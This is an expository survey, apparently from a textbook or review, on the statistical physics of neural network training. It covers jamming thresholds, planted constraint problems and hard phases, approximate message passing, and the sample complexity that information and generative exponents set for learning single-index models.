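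No general theory predicts where gradient descent stops. *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (Kent-Dobias, 2024) studies random polynomial equations on a sphere and calculates how the shape of the solution set changes. For a single equation, Kent-Dobias conjectures that one of these changes marks the energy that gradient descent reaches from a random start, but the available data do not settle this. In *Statistical physics of complex systems*, Urbani (2024) doubts that even a complete theory of pure gradient descent would be enough, because practical optimisation hardly ever uses the pure form.

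### The jamming experiments

The negative perceptron also describes a particle among obstacles. The weight vector is the particle's position, and each example is a spherical obstacle that blocks part of the surface on which the particle can move. At capacity, the obstacles leave no room for the particle, which physicists call jamming. The term comes from packings of grains, which become rigid when they are too dense for the grains to avoid touching.

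In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) looked for the same transition in deep, fully connected networks. The inputs were random points on a sphere, each labelled positive or negative with equal probability. The main loss was a quadratic hinge, which is zero if the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1/2, and otherwise is half the square of the shortfall. In the jamming analogy, an example with a positive loss corresponds to two overlapping particles. Geiger and colleagues started with a network wide enough to fit every example and narrowed it until training failed.

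The number of weights at which training failed, N*, grew in proportion to the number of examples, M, and hardly depended on the depth of the network or the dimension of the inputs. In ReLU networks with about 8,000 weights, the transition came at 2.8 to 2.9 examples per weight, so N* was about 0.35 M. There the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per weight, or roughly a quarter of all examples. For most of these, the network's output had the correct sign but was smaller in magnitude than the required 1/2.

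They also gave a physical argument for why training does not get stuck in a wide network:

1. Suppose that training has stopped near zero loss with U examples unsatisfied. Each of these curves the loss upwards in one direction, so together they can hold at most U directions in place.
2. The network's non-linearity curves the loss downwards in a fraction C₀ of the N directions.
3. If C₀N is greater than U, there is a direction in which nothing offsets the downward curvature, so the loss can still fall.
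4. U cannot exceed M, so no such trap exists once N exceeds M/C₀.

For ReLU units and random data, C₀ is about 1/2, which gives a limit of 2M. But the kink in the ReLU function at zero can hold up to about another quarter of the directions in place, which raises the limit to 4M. This is more than ten times the N* found in the experiments, so the argument explains why very wide networks train easily but not where the difficulty begins. The argument also assumes that every weight continues to affect the output. A network whose units all output zero for all the data can get stuck at any width.

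N* is a threshold for training, and narrower networks may well have solutions that training does not find. With a cross-entropy loss, Geiger and colleagues found that shorter training raised N*, and that with little training time and many examples no network in the experiment fitted the data. The choice of optimiser also shifted the transition slightly. They point out that hand-built networks can fit random data with a number of weights proportional to M, so gradient descent scales as well as these constructions. The experiments did not measure how many more weights gradient descent uses than necessary.

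Geiger and colleagues concluded that deep networks jam like ellipses, which become rigid with fewer contacts than ways to move, rather than like spheres, which have one contact for each way to move. Their networks had 0.75 unsatisfied examples per weight at the transition. Annesi and colleagues report that tree committee machines were later found to jam like spheres, so the type of jamming depends on the design of the network.

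Baldassi and colleagues found larger differences between training methods on images. A convolutional network began to fit the CIFAR-10 pictures at a width setting of 50 with stochastic gradient descent and 60 with Adam, a popular variant. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of this setting, so Adam needed about 44% more weights. On handwritten digits, changing only the initial weights also moved the threshold. A fitting threshold measured this way therefore depends on the training method as well as the network and its data.

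### Fitting the data and predicting new data

Surplus weights are a good explanation for why training can fit the data. Near its initial weights, a network is almost a linear function of its weights, so fitting M examples amounts to solving M linear equations in N unknowns, where N is the number of weights. This is generally possible when N is at least M. Fewer weights are often enough, and in the jamming experiments networks needed fewer than 0.4 weights per example. The same surplus also lets a network fit labels chosen by coin toss, which can't help it predict new labels.

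*A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018) connected the fitting threshold with the error on new data. In many models, this error peaks when the network is just wide enough to fit the training set and falls again as it gets wider, a pattern known as double descent. For the random-feature network with binary weights, the predicted error falls steadily with width, without this peak, for every kind of solution that Baldassi and colleagues examined.

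At any given width, however, some kinds of solution predict better than others. With 20 weights per example, all four algorithms fitted the training data, but simulated annealing predicted new labels much worse than the other three. Its error matched the theory for typical solutions. The error of focusing belief propagation was close to the theoretical value for the average of all typical solutions, which predicts better than a single typical solution.

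Montanari and colleagues found a similar spread in the negative perceptron when the labels depend noisily on a hidden direction. In one case with about 438 examples per weight, their bounds allow solutions with a broad range of errors, and their algorithm's solution is close to the best of them. This version of the algorithm starts from the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which points roughly along the hidden direction. The original started from a random direction, which takes no account of the hidden one. The improved version's error also fell as the margin became more negative, which loosens the constraints. The extra freedom therefore helped prediction, but only with an algorithm that chose well among the solutions.

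## Recovering a teacher network from its outputs

A student can fail to recover its teacher's weights either because the data do not determine them or because no efficient algorithm finds them. Both failures also occur in constraint problems built around a hidden solution, where they are easier to analyse.

### Planting a solution

To plant a solution, one chooses an assignment first and then draws only constraints that it satisfies. A teacher network's weights are a planted solution, because they are chosen first and then used to compute the labels.

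Planting makes some instances more likely than others. An instance with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to appear, because any of its solutions could have been the planted one. If Z is the number of solutions of an instance, then

$$P_{\text{planted}}(\text{instance}) = P_{\text{random}}(\text{instance})\times\frac{Z}{\mathbb{E}[Z]}.$$

When almost every random instance has close to the average number of solutions, the last factor hardly matters, so a planted instance looks like a random one. Physicists call this quiet planting.

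Planting in 3-SAT is not quiet, because the average number of solutions is far above the typical number. The clauses also reveal information about the planted solution. Suppose that solution sets every variable to true. Then no clause can have three negations, which leaves seven patterns of negation, and any given variable is unnegated in four of them. Each appearance of a variable therefore indicates its planted value with probability 4/7. For a variable that appears in 12 clauses, a majority vote is right about 69% of the time.

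Graph colouring has no such hint, because the colours are interchangeable. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, study a version with five colours. They plant a colouring by colouring the nodes at random, then link random pairs of nodes with different colours. Up to an average of 13.23 links per node, the planting is quiet, and the planted colouring is one of exponentially many similar ones, so no algorithm can tell which it was. Above 13.23, the planted colouring and its close neighbours outnumber all other colourings, so the graph contains enough information to recover it. But no known polynomial-time algorithm does so below 16 links per node, so the hard phase runs from 13.23 to 16.

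### Why belief propagation needs 16 links

In belief propagation, each node repeatedly sends its neighbours an estimate of how likely it is to have each colour. If all these probabilities start at 1/5, they never change, so the question is whether a small deviation grows.

With five colours, suppose one node's probability of being red is too high by a small amount ε. Its neighbour must have a different colour, so the neighbour's probability of being red falls by ε/4. A node receives many such deviations, some up and some down, so they partly cancel, but their squares add up. With c links per node, the average squared deviation is multiplied by c/16 in each round. Below c = 16, deviations die out and belief propagation returns to equal probabilities. Above 16, they grow until the probabilities favour the planted colouring. With q colours, the same argument gives a threshold of (q − 1)².

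The calculation does not depend on whether the graph determines the planted colouring. Between 13.23 and 16, the graph determines it, but belief propagation started without any information about the colouring still returns to its starting point.

### Two valleys in the free energy

Physicists describe the recovery of a hidden solution with a free energy, a function of the overlap with that solution. A low value means that assignments with that overlap make up a large share of those compatible with the data. In problems with a hard phase, the curve can have two valleys, one at low overlap and the other at or near the hidden solution. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time would reach the overlap at the lower valley. Message passing starts with no information about the solution, moves downhill and stops in the first valley it reaches, even if the other is lower.

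The table gives the densities at which this curve changes, for five-colouring and for the binary perceptron with a teacher.

| Change in the free energy | Colouring, links per node | Binary perceptron, examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| A valley appears at the hidden solution | 12.84 | present at every density |
| That valley becomes the lower one | 13.23 | 1.245 |
| The low-overlap valley disappears | 16 | 1.493 |

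Recovery becomes possible at the second change and easy for message passing at the third. Between the two, the problem resembles very pure water that stays liquid below its freezing point. Ice has the lower free energy, but the water can't freeze without first passing through states of higher free energy.

A hard phase requires this kind of abrupt transition. With three colours, the valley at the hidden solution instead develops continuously from the valley at zero overlap, and belief propagation succeeds as soon as recovery is possible.

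### The best possible student

The perceptron values in the table come from the theory of Bayes-optimal learning, which Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) review in *Neural networks*. A Bayes-optimal student has the same design as the teacher and uses the exact probabilities with which the teacher's weights and labels were generated. It averages over all possible weight vectors, weighting each by its probability given the data, and no other method has a lower average squared error. For a binary perceptron without label noise, the average is over all weight vectors that fit the examples.

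In this setting the teacher is a typical member of the set of weight vectors that fit the data. Nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others, so its overlap with a randomly chosen fit is the same as the overlap between two randomly chosen fits. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition, and it rules out the complicated patterns of overlaps that make replica calculations unreliable for random labels. Mathematicians have proved the resulting free-energy formula for the Bayes-optimal perceptron.

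Listing all the fits is impossible in practice, so the average has to be estimated. Belief propagation can do this, but every example involves every weight, so 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples require 1.5 million messages in each direction. Approximate message passing replaces these with one estimate per weight and one correction per example. Each round works as follows:

1. Predict each example's weighted sum from the current estimates of the weights, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
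2. Compare the prediction with the label. An example that is already safely on the right side produces almost no correction, and one on the wrong side produces a large correction.
3. Add up the corrections for each weight and move its estimate towards +1 or −1.
4. Subtract a term that removes the effect of the weight's own earlier estimate, which would otherwise return to it as if it were new evidence.

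### Following the algorithm with two numbers

For large N, two numbers describe the progress of approximate message passing. One is the overlap q between its estimates and the teacher's weights. The other, r, measures the strength of the evidence about a single weight. Physicists call the equations that connect them state evolution. For the binary perceptron they are

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-q^2}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H\!\left(s\sqrt{q/(1+q)}\right)}\right],\qquad q_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\!\left(r+\sqrt{r}\,z\right)\right],$$

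where s and z are standard Gaussian variables and H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds x. Gabrié and colleagues point out that the fixed points of state evolution are exactly the points where the free energy is flat.

The algorithm starts at an overlap of q = 0. With 1.4 examples per weight, the overlap rises to 0.51, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.74 in the first four rounds and levels off at 0.79. Rounding the estimates then gives the right sign for about 93% of the weights. With 1.5 examples per weight, the overlap rises more slowly near 0.89 but still reaches 1. The fixed point that stops the algorithm disappears at 1.493 examples per weight, and above this density the algorithm recovers the teacher exactly.

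In the perceptron, unlike in colouring, the low-overlap valley contains a good deal of information about the teacher's weights. Multiplying each input by its label and summing the results gives a rough estimate of them. With one example per weight, this estimate gets about 79% of the signs right, and approximate message passing gets about 85%.

The depth of the low-overlap valley also gives the number of weight vectors that fit the examples. At one example per weight, the number is about $e^{0.106N}$, or 10^46 for 1,000 weights, and a typical one has an overlap of 0.56 with the teacher. The exponent falls as examples are added and reaches zero at 1.245 examples per weight, beyond which only the teacher fits. This threshold agrees with the value of about 1.25 that Zecchina and Perrupato give.

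With 1,000 weights, the hard phase therefore runs from about 1,245 to 1,493 examples. In this range, a student can fit the data only by recovering the teacher's weights. With fewer examples, many other sets of weights also fit, and a student may still find one. These could become hard to find somewhat before they disappear, as happens with random labels.

### Hidden units that learn different things

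A network with a hidden layer can get stuck in another way. Suppose the teacher has two hidden units with unrelated weights, and its output depends on the sum of their responses. Because exchanging the two units does not change the output, both units of a student trained on little data point in the average direction of the teacher's units, which has an overlap of 0.71 with each. With more data, each student unit can align with a different teacher unit. Physicists call this change specialisation and found it in committee machines in the 1990s.

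Specialisation can have its own hard phase. In 2018, Benjamin Aubin and colleagues extended approximate message passing to committee machines and justified the free-energy formula mathematically. They found ranges in which the data allow a low error but the algorithm does not reach it.

Committee machines have only a few hidden units however many inputs they receive. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, trained on a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. In most of its experiments the first hidden layer has half as many units as there are inputs, so a network with 150 inputs has 75 units in that layer and 11,250 weights leading into it. The inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher's output is a real number with a little noise added.

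Their explanation of specialisation starts by splitting the teacher's function into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. With 150 inputs, the linear part has 150 coefficients, the quadratic part 11,325 and the cubic part 573,800. The teacher has 11,250 weights, so ten examples per weight is 112,500 examples. That is plenty for learning each coefficient separately in the first two parts, but not in the third. However, all the coefficients depend on the same weights, so the cubic and higher parts act like noise only until the student finds the weights, which give it those parts too.

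The student's error therefore depends on which of two states it reaches. It has learned only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher in the unspecialised state, while at least some of its hidden units match the teacher's in the specialised state. For ReLU hidden units with equal output weights, Barbier and colleagues calculate that the specialised state becomes optimal at about 0.44 examples per weight. If the output weights are Gaussian, the first units specialise at about 0.04 examples per weight, because units with large output weights affect the labels more and are easier to identify.

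At ten examples per weight, the data are therefore far beyond the threshold. For ReLU units with equal output weights, the errors on new data, not counting the noise in the labels, are:

| Learner | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Optimal student (calculated) | 0.00001 |
| Message passing (calculated) | 0.012 |
| Adam, during its long plateau | about 0.024 |

The message-passing algorithm, a version of approximate message passing, estimates the linear and quadratic parts and treats the rest as noise. It cannot specialise at any density, so its large error is weak evidence of what other efficient algorithms could do.

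The results for Adam, a variant of gradient descent, are better evidence. Adam's error falls quickly, stays on a plateau and then slowly approaches the specialised value. Barbier and colleagues measured how many updates Adam needs to get below the unspecialised error, using the best batch size for each network size. When the output weights are all equal, or are randomly +1 or −1, an exponential in the number of inputs fits the measurements better than a power law. With Gaussian output weights, neither fit is clearly better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight vectors in proportion to their probability given the data, gave the same pattern.

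All of these networks were small enough to specialise eventually when trained with Adam, so the claim of a hard phase depends on extrapolating the fits to larger networks. Fixing the student's output weights at the teacher's values also made the task easier. When the student had to learn those weights too, specialisation took at least ten times as many updates.

### Why one network has twice the error

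With ReLU units, Adam plateaus at twice the unspecialised error, and the Nishimori condition may explain why. The best prediction averages the outputs of many networks drawn according to their probability. The teacher's output and a single drawn network's output differ from this average by independent amounts of the same typical size. The squared differences add up, so one network has twice the error of the averaged prediction. Averaging s networks reduces the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/s.

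Adam seems to behave like a procedure that draws one such network. Barbier and colleagues also trained students wider than the teacher, which had 100 hidden units. A student with 500 units reached about the error expected from averaging five networks, which is 1.2 times the best unspecialised error. Extra width brought the student closer to the best unspecialised error but did not help it specialise in a reasonable time, whereas in the random-feature network with binary weights, widening the student ended the hard phase.

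The factor of two does not appear with tanh units. Their quadratic part is zero, so an unspecialised student can learn only the linear part, and the error at which Adam plateaus is close to the lowest an unspecialised student can reach.

With two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second. In one experiment, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stopped after partly recovering the first layer but not the second, while Adam stopped earlier, with neither layer specialised. Barbier and colleagues also calculated that deeper teachers need more examples per layer. Their theory relies on the replica method and has only a partial proof, for a special kind of hidden unit, but its predictions agree closely with the simulations.

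### Is message passing the limit for every efficient algorithm?

"Hard" has so far meant hard for message passing and a few other methods. Loureiro (2024) notes in *Wonders of high-dimensions* that approximate message passing is provably optimal among first-order methods, a broad class that includes gradient descent. Loureiro also shows a hard phase for message passing in phase retrieval, where the labels reveal the size of a weighted sum but not its sign.

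Evidence about all efficient algorithms is weaker. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) discusses finding a hidden direction in a large matrix of Gaussian noise. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method works with a weaker signal than approximate message passing does. But the proofs only show this for polynomials of constant degree, while the usual standard of evidence requires degrees that grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

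Limits for one class of algorithms have overstated how hard a problem is before. Maleki and colleagues give the example of finding a signal hidden in a four-dimensional table of noisy numbers with p entries along each side. Methods that use only approximate averages, as in the statistical query model, need on the order of p³ samples if the table is symmetric. Efficient methods based on eigenvalues or singular values need about p². For p = 100, ignoring constants, that is a million samples compared with 10,000. Similarly, Gaussian elimination can learn noiseless parity, on which gradient descent is extremely slow.

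The choice of objective can also make a problem look harder than it is. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually linked nodes hidden in a random graph. According to Maleki and colleagues, the most natural objective has an overlap gap even when the clique is large enough for efficient algorithms to find. Local search on that objective fails, but a modified objective is easy to optimise.

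Simulated annealing provides a test that does not use the message-passing equations. Earlier work had suggested that it recovers a planted colouring whenever belief propagation does, which for five colours means above 16 links per node. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi found that it needs more links. As the temperature falls, the search can leave its disordered starting state by moving towards the planted colouring or by getting trapped in one of the many clusters of assignments unrelated to it. They estimate the algorithm's threshold by comparing the temperatures at which these two things happen.

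Belief propagation avoids these traps because its equations use exact knowledge of how the graph was made, and under the Nishimori condition the unrelated clusters do not affect it. Annealing also uses the right rule for the links, but it falls out of equilibrium as it cools, so the Nishimori condition no longer keeps it from getting trapped.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi then cooled several copies of the colouring together, with a weak attraction between them. A similar method helped annealing train the binary perceptron. Even a few copies brought the threshold very close to 16. The attraction appears to make traps form gradually instead of abruptly. The best temperature for finding the planted colouring was well above zero, although the Bayes-optimal calculation corresponds to a temperature of zero.

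The two methods are very different but have nearly the same limit, which makes 16 more convincing as a general barrier. However, both work by small local updates, and an algorithm that uses the graph in another way might still do better. The attracted copies are still useful, because belief propagation can fail to converge, or give wrong probabilities, on graphs with many short loops. Annealing does not require such loops to be absent, so Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi expect it to work on a wider range of real data.

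## Functions of one hidden direction: how much data gradient descent needs

A teacher perceptron's labels depend on the input x only through one number, the weighted sum z = w\*·x, which is the projection of x onto a hidden direction w\*. Any rule with this property is a single-index model. The label is y = f(z), sometimes with added noise, and the student has to find w\* from examples. In the standard version, the student knows f, and the input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The direction w\* has length 1, so z is also a standard Gaussian.

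In high dimensions, a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to the hidden direction w\*. Their overlap is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Training first has to increase this overlap, and the amount of data this takes depends on f. For some functions a few examples per dimension are enough, while for others gradient descent needs d² or d³ examples in total.

### Phase retrieval

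In phase retrieval, f(z) = z², so the labels give the size of each projection but not its sign. The vectors w\* and −w\* produce the same labels, so w\* can at best be recovered up to its overall sign. The problem arises in imaging, where detectors record the intensity of light and lose its phase. It is also equivalent to training a single-layer network with a quadratic activation function, as *Phase Retrieval* (2022) notes.

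For a perceptron, adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives an easy first estimate of w\*. In phase retrieval the labels omit the sign, so x and −x have the same label. They are also equally likely, so the sum averages to zero. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) gives the thresholds for real-valued signals. Below 0.5 examples per dimension, no method does better than random guessing. Above 1, the data determine w\* exactly. (With d examples, each choice of the missing signs gives d linear equations in d unknowns, and so a candidate for w\*. One more example normally eliminates all the wrong candidates.) Approximate message passing recovers w\* exactly only above about 1.13.

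Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) proved in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* that message passing can reach both of its thresholds from a random starting vector. Each early round multiplies the overlap by about √(2α), where α is the number of examples per dimension, and adds random noise of order 1/√d. This factor exceeds 1 when α is above 0.5. With d = 10,000 and α = 1, the overlap starts near 0.01 and needs roughly 13 rounds to become large. The overlap levels off at about 0.92 when α is just below 1.13, and comes as close to 1 as desired when α is above that value.

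Without noise, the narrow range between 1 and 1.13 is not a hard phase, although it looks like one. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) recover w\* in polynomial time from only d + 1 examples, using the LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices. Like Gaussian elimination on parities, this method needs labels that are practically exact. With ordinary label noise, researchers still conjecture a gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find.

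### Where gradient flow gets trapped

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues applied it to phase retrieval, with the squared difference between (w·x)² and the label as the loss and the length of w fixed. Earlier guarantees for this loss required the number of examples to grow faster than d. According to *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025), on the order of d log d examples are enough to remove every bad minimum, but the smallest sufficient number is unknown.

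With few examples per dimension, the loss falls quickly, levels off well above zero and stays there. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also trained on randomly reshuffled labels, which contain no information about a teacher, and the loss levelled off at about the same value. Early on, then, gradient flow behaves as if there were no teacher. It approaches the most numerous minima, which lie at high loss and which physicists call threshold states. These minima are only just stable, because the loss has almost no curvature in their flattest directions.

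More data can therefore easily destabilise the threshold states. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, their curvature becomes negative in a single direction, which has a clear overlap with w\*. This makes them saddles with one way down, towards the teacher. Gradient flow still reaches them first and stays near them for a while, but then follows this direction to zero loss.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculated that the change happens at about 13.8 examples per dimension, roughly twelve times what message passing needs. This value relies on an approximate replica calculation, and simulations do not match it well. Most runs with up to 8,192 dimensions succeeded by about 7 examples per dimension, but some runs with 16,384 dimensions still failed at 12.

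Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota explain in *From Zero to Hero* (2024) why small problems are easier. They divided each squared error by 1 plus the label, so that a few very large labels could not dominate the loss. For this loss, the threshold states become unstable at about 6.55 examples per dimension, but a random starting point has a downhill direction towards w\* from 1.13 onwards. (The message-passing threshold is also 1.13, but this seems to be a coincidence, since the point where the downhill direction appears depends on the loss.) Between 1.13 and 6.55, gradient flow eventually loses this direction as it descends into a rougher part of the landscape.

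Whether a run succeeds in this range depends on how large its overlap becomes before the direction disappears. The overlap grows exponentially from about 1/√d, so it takes time proportional to ln d to become large. In the limit of infinite d this is always too long, but ln d grows so slowly that real problems are far from the limit. The overlap has to grow about 45-fold with 2,048 dimensions and 1,000-fold with a million, which takes only 1.8 times as long.

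Two experiments support this explanation. When Bonnaire and colleagues held the overlap at zero until the run was trapped and then released it, runs began to succeed at about 5.5 examples per dimension for every size they tried, much closer to the predicted 6.55. When they started runs along the initial downhill direction instead of at random, about 2.14 examples per dimension were enough. The random start therefore accounts for a large part of the gap between gradient flow and message passing.

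### Succeeding while bad minima remain

The same escape mechanism appeared a year earlier in the spiked matrix-tensor model, where researchers can count the bad minima. The learner sees two noisy arrays and no labels. One is a matrix whose entries contain the products $w_iw_j$ of a hidden vector's components, and the other is a three-dimensional table, or tensor, whose entries contain the products $w_iw_jw_k$. The matrix alone gives a smooth loss, and the tensor adds many minima.

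Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, derived a simple condition for gradient flow to succeed. If s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the matrix and t that of the tensor, it needs

$$s^2 > s + 2t.$$

For t = 1, this means that s must exceed 2, whereas message passing works above s = 1. They studied the landscape at three values of s:

- At s = 1.9, gradient flow gets stuck in threshold states.
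- At s = 2.3, it finds the hidden vector, although exponentially many bad minima remain.
- At s = 2.7, there are no bad minima.

The minima that remain at s = 2.3 don't stop gradient descent, because almost no random starting point leads to them. In high dimensions, nearly every run heads towards the threshold states, which are the first to become unstable as the signal strengthens. Deeper minima remain stable at stronger signals. The existence of bad minima is therefore a poor predictor of failure, as is the existence of clusters in 3-SAT.

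The condition also means a more informative tensor makes the task harder for gradient flow. As t falls to zero, the threshold for s falls to 1, the same as for message passing. Near a random start, the tensor's information about the hidden vector has a weak effect compared with the roughness the tensor adds. The condition comes from physicists' arguments and has not been proved, but it agrees closely with numerical solutions of the equations for gradient flow.

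### The information exponent

In these models, the best algorithms and gradient flow differ by a constant factor. For other functions of one hidden direction, the gap grows with d. Its size depends on the Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are

$$h_1(z) = z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

For a standard Gaussian z, these polynomials are uncorrelated and have variance 1. One can write f as a sum of them, where the coefficient $u_j$ of h_j is the average of f(z)h_j(z). The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which $u_j$ is not zero.

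Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced this exponent and showed why it matters. If the student's vector has overlap m with w\*, its average squared error is

$$2\sum_{j} u_j^2\,(1-m^j),$$

plus a constant for any label noise. Near m = 0, the lowest power of m dominates. The error therefore falls as m^k, and its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). At the start m is only about 1/√d, so a high exponent makes the slope extremely small.

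Small changes to a function can change its exponent. The function z³ has exponent 1, because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z and so contains a linear part. Subtracting 3z leaves the third Hermite polynomial (up to scale), which has exponent 3. ReLU and sigmoid functions have exponent 1, and phase retrieval has exponent 2. For targets built from parities, the leap plays the same role as the exponent.

### A million examples for a cubic

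Online gradient descent uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. For exponents of 3 and above, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that it needs about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Leaving out constants, the argument goes as follows for a step size η:

1. Each example changes the overlap by about (η/d)m^(k−1) on average, and by about η/d in a random direction.
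2. After T examples, the average changes add up to (ηT/d)m^(k−1). To match the initial overlap of 1/√d, they need T to be at least d^(k/2)/η.
3. The random changes partly cancel and add up to about η√T/d. To stay below 1/√d, they require T to be at most d/η².
4. Both conditions can hold only if η is at most d^(1−k/2). Substituting this into step 2 gives at least d^(k−1) examples.

For z³ − 3z with d = 1,000, the best step size is about 0.03. Each example then increases the overlap with w\* by about 3 × 10^−8 on average, while its random effect is about 3 × 10^−5, a thousand times larger. The overlap has roughly doubled only after a million examples, when the average increases add up to 0.03 and the random effects to about the same.

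From there, progress speeds up, because a larger overlap makes the slope steeper. Once the overlap is substantial, the rest of training takes a number of examples proportional to d. Ben Arous and colleagues tested online gradient descent on z³ − 3z in 3,000 dimensions. With random starting vectors and 90 million examples available, the runs used almost all the data they needed just to reach a noticeable overlap. Starting from an overlap of 0.5, they converged quickly with 1.5 million examples available, much as they did in phase retrieval.

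The theorem assumes that the initial overlap is positive. This assumption matters for odd exponents because a run that starts with a negative overlap moves towards zero, where the loss is almost flat.

Gradient descent on the squared loss uses the labels only through averages of y times a function of x, and methods with this restriction can succeed with fewer than d^(k−1) examples. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, review a lower bound of about d^(k/2) examples for such methods when k is at least 2, and explain that smoothing the loss landscape achieves it. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 examples instead of a million.

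### Changing the labels

The information exponent depends only on how the average label varies with z, so it can miss other information in the labels. For z³ − 3z, the label is above 2 only when z is, and below −2 only when z is. A student can therefore keep only the examples with such labels, add up the inputs with high labels and subtract those with low ones. With d = 1,000 and 20,000 examples, about 910 remain, and the result has an overlap of about 0.91 with w\*.

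This procedure replaces each label with +1, −1 or 0. The new labels correlate directly with z, so their information exponent is 1 instead of 3. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent k\* as the smallest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. Equivalently, it is the smallest k for which knowing the label changes the average of $h_k(z)$.

Transforming the labels can help even when the average label contains no information. Suppose y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The average label is zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. The average squared label is z², so squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2.

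For polynomials, the generative exponent is at most 2. To see why, let c be the largest absolute value that the polynomial takes for z between −1 and 1. Labels with absolute value above c occur only when z² is above 1. Replacing these labels by 1 and all others by 0 gives new labels that correlate with z² − 1, so their information exponent is at most 2. Learning a polynomial of any fixed degree therefore takes only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the algorithm can use such a transformation.

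### Reusing a batch

Gradient descent can make this kind of transformation without preprocessed labels if it uses the same example more than once. A gradient step on the squared loss for an example with input x and label y moves a unit's weights by an amount proportional to yx, apart from a factor that depends on the unit's response. This changes the unit's response to the same input by an amount proportional to y|x|². Since |x|² is about d, even a step size of order 1/d has a noticeable effect.

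When gradient descent reuses the example, the gradient is again y times a function of the unit's response, but the response now also depends on y. Expanding the gradient in powers of y therefore gives terms in y², y³ and higher powers. For z³ − 3z, y is uncorrelated with z but y³ is correlated with it, so the y³ term can provide a signal of exponent 1. Fresh examples do not have this effect, because in high dimensions a new input is almost perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the previous step barely changes the unit's response to it.

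*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) compared two ways of training the same two-layer ReLU network on a polynomial with information exponent 3: using fresh batches of eight examples, or taking 16,384 steps on a single batch. Reusing the batch worked clearly better, consistent with a proof that such training learns polynomials from close to d examples. Online gradient descent therefore needs many examples because it uses each one only once, whereas many practitioners pass over their data several times.

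### Functions that still need more data

Some functions remain difficult after any transformation of the labels. One example is z²e^(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4. Except at the maximum, each positive label corresponds to two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1, so the average of z² − 1 is zero for every label. The function is also even, so the averages of z and z³ are zero for every label too.

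Damian and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms need at least about d^(k\*/2) examples to learn such a function in polynomial time. They derived the same bound for all efficient algorithms from a standard conjecture about low-degree polynomials. They also gave an efficient algorithm that needs only about this many examples, or about d if k\* is 1 or 2. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

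| f(z) | Information exponent | Online gradient descent | Generative exponent | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | d | 1 | d |
| z² | 2 | d | 2 | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 2 | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | d³ | 4 | d² |

For all of these functions, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to determine w\* if computing time is unlimited. The last row therefore has a gap between d and d² examples, or between about a thousand and about a million when d = 1,000.

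"Hard" has a milder meaning here than in satisfiability. A k-SAT formula is fixed, and in the hard phase the time needed to solve it is believed to grow exponentially with N. But a learner can collect more data, and polynomial time is enough once it has about d^(k\*/2) examples. Hardness therefore means that the number of examples needed grows as a higher power of d. Only a learner limited to fewer examples faces the kind of search that makes satisfiability hard.

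Neural networks can also reach this limit, although not with ordinary training. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that transforms the labels and perturbs the weights. They proved this method needs about d^(k\*/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every generative exponent k\* of at least 2. The best earlier guarantee for gradient training was about d^(k\*−1). In their experiment on z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew approximately as d², as predicted.

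They also showed that a version of the method needs fewer examples when most of the hidden direction's d components are zero. If only r are nonzero, with r much smaller than √d, it needs about r^(k\*) examples. For d = 10,000, r = 10 and k\* = 4, that is on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

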